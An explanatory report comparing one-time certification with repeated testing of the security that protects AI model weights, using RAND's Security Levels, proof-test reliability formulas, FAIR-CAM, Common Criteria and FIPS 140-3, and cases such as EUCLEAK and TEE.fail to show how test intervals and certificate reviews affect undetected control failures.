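# Repeated testing versus one-time certification of the security protecting AI model weights and other sensitive data

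## What a certificate shows and what a test shows

Organisations check the security around sensitive data in two broad ways. An authorised body can assess it once, usually before the security is in use, and issue a certification, which formally states that a product or organisation met a standard at the time of the assessment. Or testers can repeatedly check whether the same defences still work. Payment companies, banks, nuclear plants and government contractors use one or the other, often both. Developers of advanced AI now face the same choice in checking the security of their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model.

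Suppose a developer's weight store, meaning the servers and software that hold the model's weights, passed a security assessment in January. By September, engineers have changed settings, some staff have left, and attackers have had eight months to learn new methods. The certificate shows only that an assessor found the store's security good enough in January. The lack of any detected breach since then adds little, because the most advanced attackers usually stay inside a system for years before anyone finds them, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND.

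### Why a stolen model stays stolen

A developer cannot revoke copied weights the way it can change a stolen password. Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own hardware, out of the developer's sight, and can remove its safety constraints, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes for models whose makers publish the weights on purpose. A thief also avoids nearly all of the expense of producing the model. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, against less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens (word fragments) for someone who already has the weights. Those figures date from 2024, but the gap would remain large even if they changed considerably. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable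 models of its time "irreversibly leaked", and cites press coverage of models from Meta and the French company Mistral.

The largest models are harder to steal because they run to terabytes, and copying that much data takes time and bandwidth. Developers can slow a thief further with an egress limit, which caps how much data can leave a protected system in a given time. At 10 gigabytes a day, removing a two-terabyte model would take 200 days. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about these limits. Some thought they were extremely useful and caused little inconvenience, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to legitimate work. Egress limits are easy to understand, so they are a useful example for what follows.

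### Secure against whom?

An approval means little unless it specifies what kind of attacker the security should stop. RAND therefore defines its five Security Levels, SL1 to SL5, by the strength of that attacker. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprints the definitions with the resources each kind of attacker could put into one operation.

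| Level | Attacker it should stop | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access but far less money and skill |
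| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-level institutions | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years, up to $1 billion |

Attackers differ widely in strength. For example, according to a RAND (2024) press release, an amateur has a less than 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in the machine-learning software around a model, while a top state has a more than 80 percent chance.

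RAND built the scale from interviews with 32 experts and from their ratings of 38 routes of attack. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about the levels near the top. Some thought the SL3 controls were sufficient against everyone, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Reflecting this disagreement, RAND wrote that an SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, but that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to" do so. In 2024 it judged SL5 out of reach. RAND also presented its lists of measures as guidance for security teams, not as a complete standard or a compliance regime.

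People still use the levels as ratings. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*, the Financial Times cited two people familiar with the matter in reporting that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* also cites Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official, who told the newspaper that neither company was fully at SL3. Neither account makes clear which controls the assessors examined, or when, so a reader cannot tell whether "SL3" here describes planned defences or defences that somebody has tried to break.

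### Three questions about one control

A control, or safeguard, is a single technical, physical or organisational measure that protects an asset. The egress limit is a control, and it can fail in three different places.

A control's design may be inadequate. Design effectiveness means that a control would achieve its purpose if it worked as described. For a two-terabyte model, a cap on outgoing data of 10 gigabytes a day plausibly meets this standard, but a cap of one terabyte an hour does not, since a thief could take the whole model in two hours. A well-designed control may also be installed incorrectly, for example if engineers put the cap on the main connection but overlook the backup line. Or it may be well designed and properly installed, but stop working for a while. Operating effectiveness means that the control worked throughout a stated period. If an engineer lifted the cap for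 one weekend in May to move a large backup and restored it on Monday, the store would pass inspections in January and September, even though it had no limit for two days in between.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) makes a similar distinction. Under its *Risk Management Framework (RMF)*, assessors determine whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". The last criterion covers design, because a badly designed control can operate exactly as intended and still fail to prevent theft of the weights. When NIST announced the 2021 draft of its assessment manual, *Assessing Security and Privacy Controls in Information Systems and Organizations*, it warned against treating assessments as checklists or as paperwork for passing audits.

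### Which check answers which question

Certification mostly addresses design and installation on the date of the assessment. Self-attestation, an organisation's own signed statement that it meets a requirement, can cover design, installation and operating effectiveness, but the evidence is the signer's word. In an audit, an examiner, usually from outside, compares records and systems with stated criteria. An audit can cover a single date or a whole period, and SOC 2 reports, which accountants issue on service companies' controls, come in both forms. Only an audit of a period provides evidence of operating effectiveness, and even then the examiner normally works from samples and logs that the company kept.

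Other checks examine the machines themselves. A vulnerability scan is an automated search of systems for known weaknesses. Scans are cheap and find a lot. RAND cites data from the security company Qualys in which automated scans found known vulnerabilities or other security problems on about 40 percent of websites. But a scan finds only flaws that have already been catalogued, and it cannot show whether 10 gigabytes a day is the right cap.

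A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a defined set of systems, within an agreed time and scope. It can expose bad installation and sometimes bad design. A successful break-in proves that a way in exists, but a failed attempt proves much less. If a team has a one-in-five chance of breaking in, four tests in five will produce a clean report that looks just like the report on a far stronger system. Yet if five independent attackers of the same skill tried, there would be about a two-in-three chance that at least one would succeed. RAND attaches the same caution to its own feasibility scores, which concern a single operation.

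In a red-team exercise, people simulate an attack by a particular kind of adversary, which also tests whether the defenders notice and respond. If the imitation is good, this check comes closer than the others to answering the question in RAND's table, whether a given store would stop a given attacker. However, a team of ten consultants cannot, in three months, realistically imitate an adversary that has a thousand specialists and years to work.

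Continuous monitoring means checking controls and systems on an ongoing basis, mostly automatically, with alerts when something changes. It is the natural way to learn about the weekend in May. It is poor at catching design flaws, because if a cap was set too high from the start, eight months of monitoring can show that the setting never changed without revealing that it was wrong.

### Four ways an approval can mislead

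The January approval may have been wrong from the start. Heartbleed, a flaw in the widely used encryption software OpenSSL, became public in 2014, and attackers had reportedly exploited it for months by then. Anyone who had approved a system running the affected version had approved a vulnerable system, through no negligence of their own. Repeating the same assessment would have produced the same wrong answer. Only a different or deeper test, or new information from outside, can reveal this kind of error.

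Control drift is the gradual or sudden loss of a control's effect after its approval, through changes to settings, systems or staff. For example, somebody may raise the egress limit and forget to lower it, or a departed employee's account may stay open. Repeating the January test unchanged will detect this kind of fault if it still exists on the day of the test.

The protected system can also change while every approved control still works. If a research team copies the weights to a second cluster to run experiments, the cap protects only one of the two copies. RAND lists additional, less secure copies among its routes of attack, and notes that a thief can succeed through such a copy even where security is otherwise comprehensive. A repeat test catches this only if its scope includes the new copy. Testers working from January's list of servers would miss it. An event-triggered test, which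 is required after a change or an incident regardless of schedule, suits this problem better.

Finally, a store that hasn't changed can become less secure because attackers improve. In Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (2026), a US official says a new AI model found vulnerabilities in systems that had presumably passed government approval. Senator Mark Warner told a hearing that the model had needed only hours to get into "almost all of our classified systems". He attributed this to the head of the National Security Agency (NSA), which declined to comment, so the scale of the finding rests on a second-hand remark. More than 100 cybersecurity specialists and executives wrote to the government that Anthropic's models are good at such work but "not uniquely good". If they are right, defenders cannot count on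 keeping the capability to themselves. A repeat test catches this kind of failure only if the testers have improved as well, because testers using last year's tools would pass the store again.

Even an excellent repeat test cannot protect encrypted data that has already been copied. According to Daily Sabah, the NSA has called unspecified discoveries by AI companies a "significant threat" to encryption, though not an immediate and widespread one. Gupta reports that the agency also warned that adversaries already collect encrypted material in the hope of reading it later. A test in September might reveal that the encryption used in January is no longer strong enough, but it would not protect a file that someone copied in March.

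### The case for certifying once

Some security decisions are hard to change later. RAND's SL4 measures include hardware-enforced limits on output rate, and its SL5 measures call for rethinking how companies build data centres; some of this work may take years. A reviewer who rejects the plans can still get the building changed, while a tester who arrives after the machines are running can mostly just report the problems. The reviewer also has leverage, because they can withhold the permission to operate or the contract that the developer wants.

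A fixed standard makes results comparable too. RAND observes that organisations left to define their own requirements can reach wildly different ideas of what robust security needs. Two certificates against one standard mean roughly the same thing, while two penetration tests with different scopes and differently skilled teams do not. (RAND sees the opposite danger as well, that a detailed standard draws attention away from what a particular organisation needs.)

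Testing also has drawbacks besides the fee. A realistic attack on a live system can interrupt service. Serious testers want the design documents and the code, so more people learn how the defences work, and RAND counts vendors with access to information among the routes of attack. Companies already manage this risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies routinely share sensitive information with penetration testers and financial auditors under controlled terms. Even so, each additional test gives up some secrecy in exchange for knowledge of how well the defences work.

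### The case for testing again

Three of the four failures arise after the approval, so even a careful assessment in January could not find them. They can be simple. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated exposed credentials, misconfigured systems and former employees as usable routes even for the weakest attackers, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. The experts were rating routes to the know-how behind AI models, which is harder to contain than weights, but weight stores also have passwords, settings and departing staff. Such mistakes accumulate through ordinary work. Since nobody can recall stolen weights, finding a mistake before a thief does is far more useful than finding it afterwards.

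Brundage and colleagues argue that an accurate audit conclusion about an AI company can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". They propose that each finding list its assumptions and expire automatically when a key assumption no longer holds. Auditors would examine slow-changing areas such as governance periodically, review major changes and serious incidents as they happen, and monitor fast-changing areas such as configurations continuously. The proposal is based on how quickly AI systems change, not on measurements of how quickly the defences around stored model weights weaken.

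Anyone who adopts repeated testing must also choose a test interval, the time between consecutive tests of a control. A yearly or monthly test would have missed the weekend in May unless it happened to fall on one of those two days.

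## How the test interval determines how long a broken control goes unnoticed

A fault that causes no visible trouble can last until somebody tests for it, so its duration depends mainly on the test interval. To calculate the effect, suppose an access rule lets only six engineers read the weight store. On average it fails once every two years, for instance because someone adds a large group to the permission list for a project and never removes it. While the rule is broken, hundreds of other employees can read the weights.

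Call the failure rate λ, so that here λ = 0.5 per year, and assume that a working rule is equally likely to fail on any day, however old it is. The chance that the rule still works t years after a successful test is then e^(−λt), and the chance that it is broken is 1 − e^(−λt). This second number starts at zero and climbs. Suppose that every T years a perfect test finds any fault and engineers fix it at once. The number then drops back to zero and the climb starts again, so the average over one interval is also the long-run average:

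average share of time broken = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−λt)) dt = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT))/(λT)

When λT is small, the control is broken and unnoticed for roughly λT/2 of the time. About λ faults occur each year, and each starts at a random point between two tests, so it lasts half an interval on average before a test finds it.

| Test interval | Share of time broken | Short formula, λT/2 | Broken days per year |
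|---|---|---|---|
| None for three years | 48% | 75% | 176 |
| Yearly | 21% | 25% | 78 |
| Quarterly | 6% | 6% | 22 |
| Monthly | 2% | 2% | 7 to 8 |

The short formula is far off when a rule goes unchecked for three years, because it counts new failures in a rule that is already broken. The benefit of testing more often also shrinks quickly. Going from yearly to quarterly testing reduces the time the rule is broken by 56 days a year with three extra tests, while going from quarterly to monthly reduces it by another 14 days with eight extra tests.

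### Proof tests in safety engineering

The formula comes from industrial safety. A shutdown valve on a chemical plant may stay open for years, and operators can't tell by looking whether it would close in an emergency, so they test it. IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems, calls this a proof test. The 61508 Association's *Reliability* (2024), guidance from an industry group, plots the chance of failure as a saw-tooth curve that returns to zero at each test, and derives an average of λT/2. *Partial Proof Testing Example*, from the UK safety regulator HSE, takes the same formula from the British edition of the standard, on the conditions that repairs are quick compared with the test interval and that real emergencies come no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as the tests.

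Safety components fail much less often than the access rule in the example. *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives an example of a component that is tested yearly and has two hidden failures per million hours, so about 56 years would pass before its first failure. The access rule fails nearly 30 times as often as this component.

Plant operators also choose a tolerable share of broken time and solve the formula for the test interval. *How to decide the proof test frequency?*, a guide from the consultancy Risknowlogy, quotes the 2016 edition of IEC 61511, the process industry's standard, which requires operators to set test frequency through this kind of calculation. If a developer would accept the access rule being broken 1 percent of the time, T is 2 × 0.01/0.5, or 0.04 years, which is about two weeks.

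That answer is only as accurate as the estimate of λ. The 61508 Association warns that failure rates of similar components often vary by up to a factor of three above or below the norm. If the access rule's failure rate is equally uncertain, the rule could be broken anywhere from 2 to 17 percent of the time under quarterly testing.

### A version for security controls

The closest published equivalent in security is FAIR-CAM, a model for measuring how much individual controls reduce risk. FAIR Institute's *An Overview of FAIR-CAM* gives this formula for a control that either works fully or not at all:

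reliability = (1 − VF/365)^VD

VF is how many times a year the control stops working as intended, and VD is how many days each lapse lasts. One lapse a year lasting 36 days gives a reliability of about 91 percent, and shortening the lapse to seven days raises it to 98 percent.

The test interval enters the calculation through VD. In the institute's worked example, a company checks the firewall in front of a web application every 90 days, so a lapse lasts 45 days on average. With two lapses a year, the firewall works about 78 percent of the time. The safety engineers' formula gives 79 percent for the same figures. The institute estimates that such a firewall would cut the yearly chance of a breach from 10 percent to about 2 percent, though it calls its numbers illustrative.

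The 45-day average also depends on somebody fixing the fault on the day of the test. The FAIR Institute notes that organisations often do not or cannot do this, and the delay adds to the exposure. If a quarterly test finds the broken access rule and the repair comes a month later, the fault lasts an average of two and a half months instead of one and a half.

### Tests that miss faults

Real tests miss things. Suppose each test finds an existing fault with probability d, independently of earlier tests. The first test comes on average T/2 after the fault starts. Each miss adds another full interval, and the expected number of misses before a success is (1 − d)/d, so:

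mean unnoticed time ≈ T/2 + T(1 − d)/d

A quarterly test that finds half of faults (d = 0.5) leaves them in place for an average of 1.5 + 3 = 4.5 months, compared with 1.5 months for a perfect quarterly test. A monthly test with the same d also averages 1.5 months. A yearly test that finds 90 percent of faults averages more than seven months. On these figures, a mediocre monthly scan does better than an excellent yearly examination, provided that each scan has an independent chance of finding the fault.

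Rausand and Lundteigen point out in *Imperfect Proof-Testing* that a statement such as "the test has 50 percent coverage" can have two meanings. It may mean that each test has an even chance of finding any fault, or that the test can detect half of the kinds of fault and will never detect the rest, however often it is repeated. Faults of the undetectable kinds last until an emergency exposes them or engineers overhaul the whole system.

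Suppose a developer tests the access rule quarterly and rebuilds its permissions from scratch every three years. If each test has an even chance of finding any fault, the rule is broken about 14 percent of the time. If instead the test can never detect half of all faults, the rule is broken about 32 percent of the time, and switching to monthly tests lowers that only to 30 percent. The developer would then gain much more from changing the test than from running it more often.

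Safety engineers use tests with such gaps because a realistic test may mean disturbing a running process, which can be impossible or dangerous. For this reason, Gabriel, Menck and Hildebrandt (2016), in *Pfd formulae considering imperfect proof tests*, call the assumption that tests reveal every hidden failure "overly optimistic for many applications". Security teams have the same problem with realistic attacks on live systems. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a compromise in which operators frequently close a valve slightly, which shows whether it is stuck without stopping production, and only occasionally close it fully. A similar scheme for the access rule would combine a monthly scan that can detect half the kinds of fault with a yearly test that finds them all. The rule would then be broken about 12 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for the yearly test alone.

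### What a clean sample proves

Testers who cannot check every case check a sample, as auditors usually do. Suppose an examiner wants to know whether a company closes the accounts of departing employees on time, picks 25 departures at random from a large number, and finds no exceptions. If the company fails in a share p of cases, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − p)^25, which equals 5 percent when p is about 11 percent. The clean sample therefore rules out failure rates above about 11 percent at 95 percent confidence, but a company that fails to close one account in twenty on time would still pass more than a quarter of the time. To rule out failure rates above 5 percent with the same confidence, the examiner needs 59 clean cases, and to rule out rates above 1 percent, 299.

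This arithmetic works only for random samples. NIST's *Information Security Continuous Monitoring for Federal Information Systems and Organizations* (Dempsey, Chawla and colleagues, 2011) warns that results are less reliable when samples are small or not random. It allows testers to supplement the random sample with specific items that worry them, and notes that automated data collection can reduce the need to sample.

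Sampling is particularly likely to miss short, rare lapses. In the earlier example, an engineer lifted the egress limit for one weekend in May. An examiner who checks the settings on 25 random days of that year has about a 13 percent chance of picking a day from that weekend.

### What changes when someone is attacking

Testing shortens how long faults last but does not prevent them. With λ = 0.5, the chance that the access rule fails at least once in a given year is 1 − e^(−0.5), or 39 percent, whether the developer tests it yearly or hourly. Lowering that chance requires fewer or safer changes. FAIR-CAM treats this as a separate task from monitoring, with examples that include restricting administrator privileges and checking configurations before they go live.

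An attacker who tries once, at a random time, has a 6 percent chance of finding the quarterly-tested rule broken, while one who is already inside the network and can wait all year has up to a 39 percent chance. Shorter intervals help against the patient attacker only if exploiting the fault takes time. If finding the fault and copying the weights takes three weeks, then under quarterly testing more than three-quarters of faults last long enough for the attacker to finish, but under monthly testing fewer than a third do. If both take only an afternoon, neither schedule helps much, and the developer needs continuous monitoring with someone ready to respond.

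*When to Invest in Security?* (2017) models security as a game in which attacker and defender each choose when to move, instead of assuming random failure. The outcome is the share of time each side controls the resource, which depends on how long the protection holds and how long the defender takes to detect the attack and react. That measure suits a hijacked server, which the defender can take back, but not stolen weights.

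Faults also tend to occur together. Lundteigen and Rausand analyze a system of three sensors that works as long as two of them do. If one failure in ten has a cause that disables all three, such shared causes account for about 87 percent of the system's expected downtime. An access rule and an egress limit that depend on the same administrator account could also fail together. The 61508 Association recommends staggering the tests of redundant parts, and checking the others immediately when a test finds one broken. Two independent controls like the access rule, both tested on the same day each quarter, would both be broken at once about 0.5 percent of the time. Staggering the tests would lower that figure.

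Monitoring can also break. *Control Physiology* ran 1,000 simulations of a hospital facing ransomware, using FAIR-CAM's rules. One degraded monitoring control let undetected faults build up across everything it covered. When outside events degraded several controls together, their effectiveness differed by about 17 percent from the value given by the FAIR-CAM formula. The gap disappeared when controls drifted only for internal reasons. Because these results come from a simulation, they don't show how often real hospitals suffer such failures.

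The formula doesn't cover new attack methods, because the access rule hasn't drifted when somebody discovers a way around it. In that case, d is zero for a test that only compares the current settings with the approved ones. FAIR-CAM accordingly lists threat intelligence (information about new attacker capabilities) separately from the monitoring of controls.

### Choosing an interval in practice

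NIST's monitoring guidance sets no standard interval. It gives federal agencies ten factors to weigh:

- how often the control is likely to change, which NIST calls its volatility
- how much harm a failure of the system would cause
- whether the control or component performs a critical function
- weaknesses that earlier assessments found
- the organisation's tolerance for risk
- current information about threats
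- current information about vulnerabilities
- the results of risk assessments
- the results of reviews of the monitoring strategy itself
- reporting requirements

Volatility is close to λ, and most of the other factors concern how bad a failure would be or how likely an attacker is to exploit it. In NIST's examples, configuration settings change often and may need frequent, preferably automated, checks, while procedures for screening staff seldom change. If a manufacturer issues patches monthly, an agency might scan that product at least monthly. Even parts of a single control can need different schedules. The types of account on a system rarely change, but people often leave, so checks that their accounts are closed should be more frequent. Incidents, new threats and significant changes can also justify a test when they occur.

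If each test costs c, a control breaks λ times a year, and a year with a broken control costs h in expected harm, then testing every T years costs roughly c/T + hλT/2 per year. This total is lowest when T = √(2c/(hλ)), so a control that fails four times as often should be tested twice as often. The square root makes the interval less sensitive to errors in λ, but h is mostly a guess for model weights.

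Published figures for λ are scarce. The FAIR Institute says data on how often controls lapse may be hard to find, and suggests using expert estimates or industry benchmarks until organisations collect their own. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026), which models the risk that attackers exploit known flaws, omits the decay of controls and lists it as a future refinement. *SoK* (2026), a study of product certification, gives examples of lapses, such as a setting changed for troubleshooting and never changed back, but no rate.

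*Demo* (2026), which presents a tool for sorting configuration changes by severity, repeats "industry data" that two-thirds of organisations experience measurable drift every week. This figure is not an independent measurement, and it counts any difference between the declared and actual configuration of cloud systems, including many harmless ones. In its own evaluation, the tool cut alerts by 73 percent while keeping 94 percent of security coverage. The two-thirds figure therefore cannot be used as a failure rate for any particular control.

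A developer can estimate the fault rate λ from its own test results. The 61508 Association similarly advises operators to keep reviewing equipment performance and revise their calculations. If a developer tests 40 similar access rules frequently and thoroughly and finds five faults in a year, it would estimate λ at 0.125 faults per rule per year. With so few faults, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.29.

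## Certified hardware, where one evaluation before sale is the norm

If one thorough evaluation is enough for any safeguard, it should be enough for a security chip. The access rule in the previous section broke because people kept editing its permissions, but they have far fewer chances to change a chip. Its maker fixes the circuits, and often the software too, before sale, so the chip should behave the same way five years later unless it wears out or somebody tampers with it. λ in the earlier formula is therefore close to zero, and repeating the same test every quarter would find almost nothing. A design error, however, goes into every unit, and the maker may be unable to correct it after sale.

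Two certification schemes matter most. Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating security products such as smart cards. FIPS 140-3 is a US government standard for cryptographic modules, the devices or software that encrypt data and hold the keys.

### How a Common Criteria evaluation works

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) sets the rules for Common Criteria certificates in the European Union and bars makers from assessing their own products. A maker writes a security target, a document listing the protections it claims for one product. It can choose these claims itself or follow a protection profile, a ready-made set of requirements for a category such as passport chips. An accredited laboratory then tests whether the product works as claimed and searches it for vulnerabilities, using the source code where necessary. A certification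 body reviews the laboratory's findings and issues the certificate.

Evaluators search for vulnerabilities at one of five levels. Levels 1 and 2 lead to a certificate of "substantial" assurance, and levels 3 to 5 lead to one of "high" assurance. Higher levels assume a more skilled and better-equipped attacker, so a buyer can use the level to judge roughly which attackers the product should stop, as with RAND's Security Levels for systems that store model weights.

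A certificate normally lasts at most five years, though a national authority can approve a longer period. It applies only to the version the laboratory examined, and the maker must promise that the units it sells under the certificate are "strictly identical" to that version. The certificate may also cover only part of a product, and the product can earn it against modest claims, so buyers need to read the security target.

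### How a FIPS 140-3 validation works

The US and Canadian governments run the FIPS programme jointly and call their certification "validation". An accredited laboratory tests a module against the standard, and the programme's staff review the laboratory's report. The standard has four levels. At Level 3, for example, a module with a removable cover must erase its secret keys when someone opens the cover. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program CMVP*, validated modules stay on an active list for five years.

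NIST can also remove a module from that list early, without a retest, when it retires an algorithm the module relies on. The module then moves to a historical list, and agencies may keep it in existing systems but should not put it into new ones. NIST has scheduled the same move for all remaining certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 standard, and 21 September 2026 is the last day agencies can use those modules in new systems.

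### A patched product is not the certified product

Many certified products contain software, and researchers sometimes find flaws in it. If the maker fixes a flaw, the product is no longer identical to the one the laboratory examined.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) divides changes into minor ones, which leave the certificate's assurance intact, and major ones, which may weaken it and should lead to a re-evaluation. Its examples of major changes include a fix for an exploitable vulnerability. Re-evaluating such a fix makes sense because a hurried one can introduce a new flaw. But until the re-evaluation ends, customers must choose between a certified version with a known vulnerability and a repaired version without a certificate. Customers whose contracts require certified products may have to keep using the vulnerable version.

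The US programme reduced this conflict under its older standard. atsec's *Zen, or the Art of FIPS Certificate Maintenance* (2020), a guide from a testing company, describes a fast route for fixing flaws listed in the public CVE catalogue of known vulnerabilities. A laboratory retested the functions that the patch might have affected, NIST waived its fee, and the programme updated the certificate without extending its expiry date. If more than 30 percent of the security-relevant parts had changed, the maker needed essentially a new validation. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Management Manual* (2024) also lists a separate route for published vulnerabilities.

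An annex to the European regulation, which Lexaris reprints, also lets a certificate include the maker's process for producing patches. The laboratory assesses that process in advance, and the maker then applies patches under it. Customers get patches sooner, but the certificate then depends partly on whether the maker keeps following the process, which is a question of operating effectiveness.

### EUCLEAK

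In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the security company NinjaLab published *EUCLEAK*, which describes a flaw in the cryptographic library of the German chip maker Infineon. The library runs on Infineon's security chips, including the one in the YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in to accounts. The attack uses a side channel, meaning it reads a secret from the chip's physical behaviour, here its faint electromagnetic radiation, instead of breaking the underlying mathematics.

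The chip proves its identity by signing messages with a standard method called ECDSA. For each signature it picks a new secret number k and computes

s = k⁻¹(h + rd) mod n

Here d is the chip's permanent secret key, h is a number computed from the message, r is a part of the signature that depends on k, and n is a public constant. Anyone who learns k for a single signature can rearrange the equation to find the permanent key:

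d = r⁻¹(sk − h) mod n

The weak point was the calculation of k⁻¹. The time Infineon's code took for this step varied with the secret numbers involved, and the radiation revealed the variation.

An attacker needed to hold the device, open it and record its electromagnetic emissions for a few minutes, using about $11,000 of equipment and considerable expertise. With the key d, the attacker could build a working copy of the YubiKey, though breaking into an account would often require the owner's password as well. The equipment costs slightly more than the $10,000 that an SL2 attacker on RAND's scale can spend on a whole operation, but an SL3 crime syndicate could easily afford it. *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* (Kondziela, 2025) describes how the security company NCC Group reproduced the attack.

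According to Roche, the flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. If each evaluation had had an independent 4 percent chance of finding it, the chance of all 80 missing it would have been just under 4 percent (0.96^80). So either each evaluation had a very small chance of finding the flaw, or the evaluations were not independent.

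The evaluations behind the 80 certificates were probably not independent, and they may have included far fewer than 80 fresh examinations of Infineon's code. Common Criteria allows composite evaluation, in which a laboratory evaluates a product together with an already certified component inside it, such as a card with its chip. Under the European Commission's current rules, the laboratory that evaluated the component shares relevant information with the next one, and laboratories can reuse earlier results. This avoids a lot of duplicated work, but a wrong conclusion about the chip can carry over to every product built on it.

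An 81st evaluation with the same methods would therefore probably have passed the library again. It could have caught other problems, such as the maker quietly switching to a different version of the software. Only a test that measured how the radiation varied during this calculation would have found EUCLEAK. Roche first studied the flaw on a smart card with a similar chip that he could program himself, and then carried out the attack on a YubiKey. Evaluators can obtain design documents and source code, so they were better placed than he was to find the flaw.

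The 14 years show that evaluators can share a blind spot for a long time, but not how many blind spots they have or how often evaluations fail. When a laboratory catches a flaw before sale, the maker fixes it and the public rarely hears of it, while flaws that laboratories miss can become famous.

Infineon patched the library, and Kondziela reports that YubiKeys with firmware 5.7 or later are not vulnerable. But owners cannot update a YubiKey's firmware, so anyone with an older key had to replace it or accept the risk. The same restriction keeps attackers from installing their own firmware. When *EUCLEAK* appeared, the flawed library was certified, but as far as Roche knew, the patched version had not yet passed a Common Criteria evaluation.

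### Confidential computing and remote attestation

A developer can encrypt model weights on a disk and on a network, but ordinary chips must decrypt them to run the model. Confidential computing protects the weights while the model runs. The processor sets aside an area of memory that the rest of the machine cannot read, even if an attacker controls the operating system, and decrypts the weights only there.

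The developer also needs to know that the machine at the other end really provides this protection. Remote attestation supplies the evidence, typically as follows:

1. The manufacturer builds a secret signing key into the chip.
2. As the chip starts, it computes a digital fingerprint of each piece of firmware (built-in software) that it loads.
3. The chip signs the fingerprints with its key, together with a new random number from the developer, which prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer.
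4. The developer's software checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with an approved list.
5. If everything matches, the developer's software releases the key that decrypts the weights.

Attestation now automatically repeats part of the certifier's check at each use, testing whether this is the approved device running the approved software. If the developer requires attestation every hour, a chip that has restarted with the wrong firmware goes unnoticed for half an hour on average. However, fingerprints taken at start-up do not change if malicious code gets in later. Attestation also cannot reveal a flaw in the approved design, so a chip with a EUCLEAK-type flaw would correctly prove that it was running the approved firmware. Anyone who extracts the signing key can forge valid attestations, and more frequent checks would not reveal the forgery.

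In *TEE.fail* (2025), academic researchers placed a device that cost less than $1,000 to build between a server's processor and its memory. The processor always encrypted the same data at the same address in the same way, so the researchers could infer secrets from patterns in the encrypted traffic. They recovered a key that let them forge attestations from Intel processors and then run AI workloads on Nvidia chips without the protection that the attestations were supposed to confirm.

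Chip makers respond to this kind of research by saying that physical attacks are outside their threat model, the set of attacks a product is meant to stop. That is a fair description of what they sold, and the exclusion matters little to a buyer who mainly fears hackers on the internet. But a developer that rents machines in someone else's data centre gives the owner's staff physical access to them, and RAND's SL3 already includes insiders.

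### What the SL5 draft requires of hardware

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protection against the most capable states, treats encryptors and AI chips differently. Encryptors, which protect traffic between a developer's sites, must be validated to at least FIPS 140-3 Level 3. Each connection also needs at least two encryptors in series, from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the traffic.

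EUCLEAK suggests a weakness in this rule. The draft treats suppliers as different if different companies produce the encryptors, but those companies could buy the same chip or use the same cryptographic library. The two encryptors would then share any flaw in that component. A developer would need to check what is inside each encryptor as well as who made it.

Thiergart and colleagues also leave open whether Level 3 is good enough against states. They point out that NSA-certified encryptors meet a higher standard, but only the government and its contractors can get them. They are not sure that even several validated encryptors in series can secure a long-distance connection.

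For accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI models, the draft lists required functions instead of naming a certificate. Each accelerator must:

- have a built-in identity and support remote attestation
- block the host, the ordinary computer that controls it, from reading protected memory
- encrypt data that it sends to other accelerators
- run only signed code
- resist tampering wherever data is unencrypted

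Current products fall short of this. In Nvidia's Blackwell chips, memory isolation and code checks depend on the host's processor, so an attack on that processor can undermine the accelerator too. Commercial threat models exclude physical attacks, which the draft includes. Current products also have no mechanism to stop an attacker from leaking data by combining several operations that are each permitted.

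Chip makers must include these features before they finalise a design for manufacture, so the developer cannot add them later. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want developers to negotiate with chip makers years in advance. They also want developers to test a sample of the accelerators before accepting a delivery, to confirm that the host cannot read protected memory, that attestation works and that the chips reject unsigned code. After that, developers should check attestations continuously, keep logs that reveal tampering, and physically inspect critical hardware from time to time. These checks can catch a defective or altered chip, but they are much less likely to expose a subtle flaw that every chip in the sample shares.

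### When to reopen a certificate

Certification is most useful here as a check on design. A specialised laboratory can examine source code and chip layouts that a maker would never give to every customer, and one examination serves all of them. A developer buying a few hundred encryptors could not reproduce that work. But certification cannot cover attacks that are not yet known or what happens to a product at a customer's site, so certain events should prompt a new review well before the five years end.

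| Event | What to examine |
|---|---|
| Someone publishes a flaw in the product, or in a chip or library inside it | Which devices contain the affected part, and whether to patch or replace them |
| The maker changes or patches the product | The changed functions and anything that depends on them |
| A new attack method appears, although the product is unchanged | Whether the product resists that method |
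| The owner moves the device or gives new people physical access | Whether the certified protection still fits the likely attacker |
| An authority retires an algorithm or a standard | How soon to replace the device |

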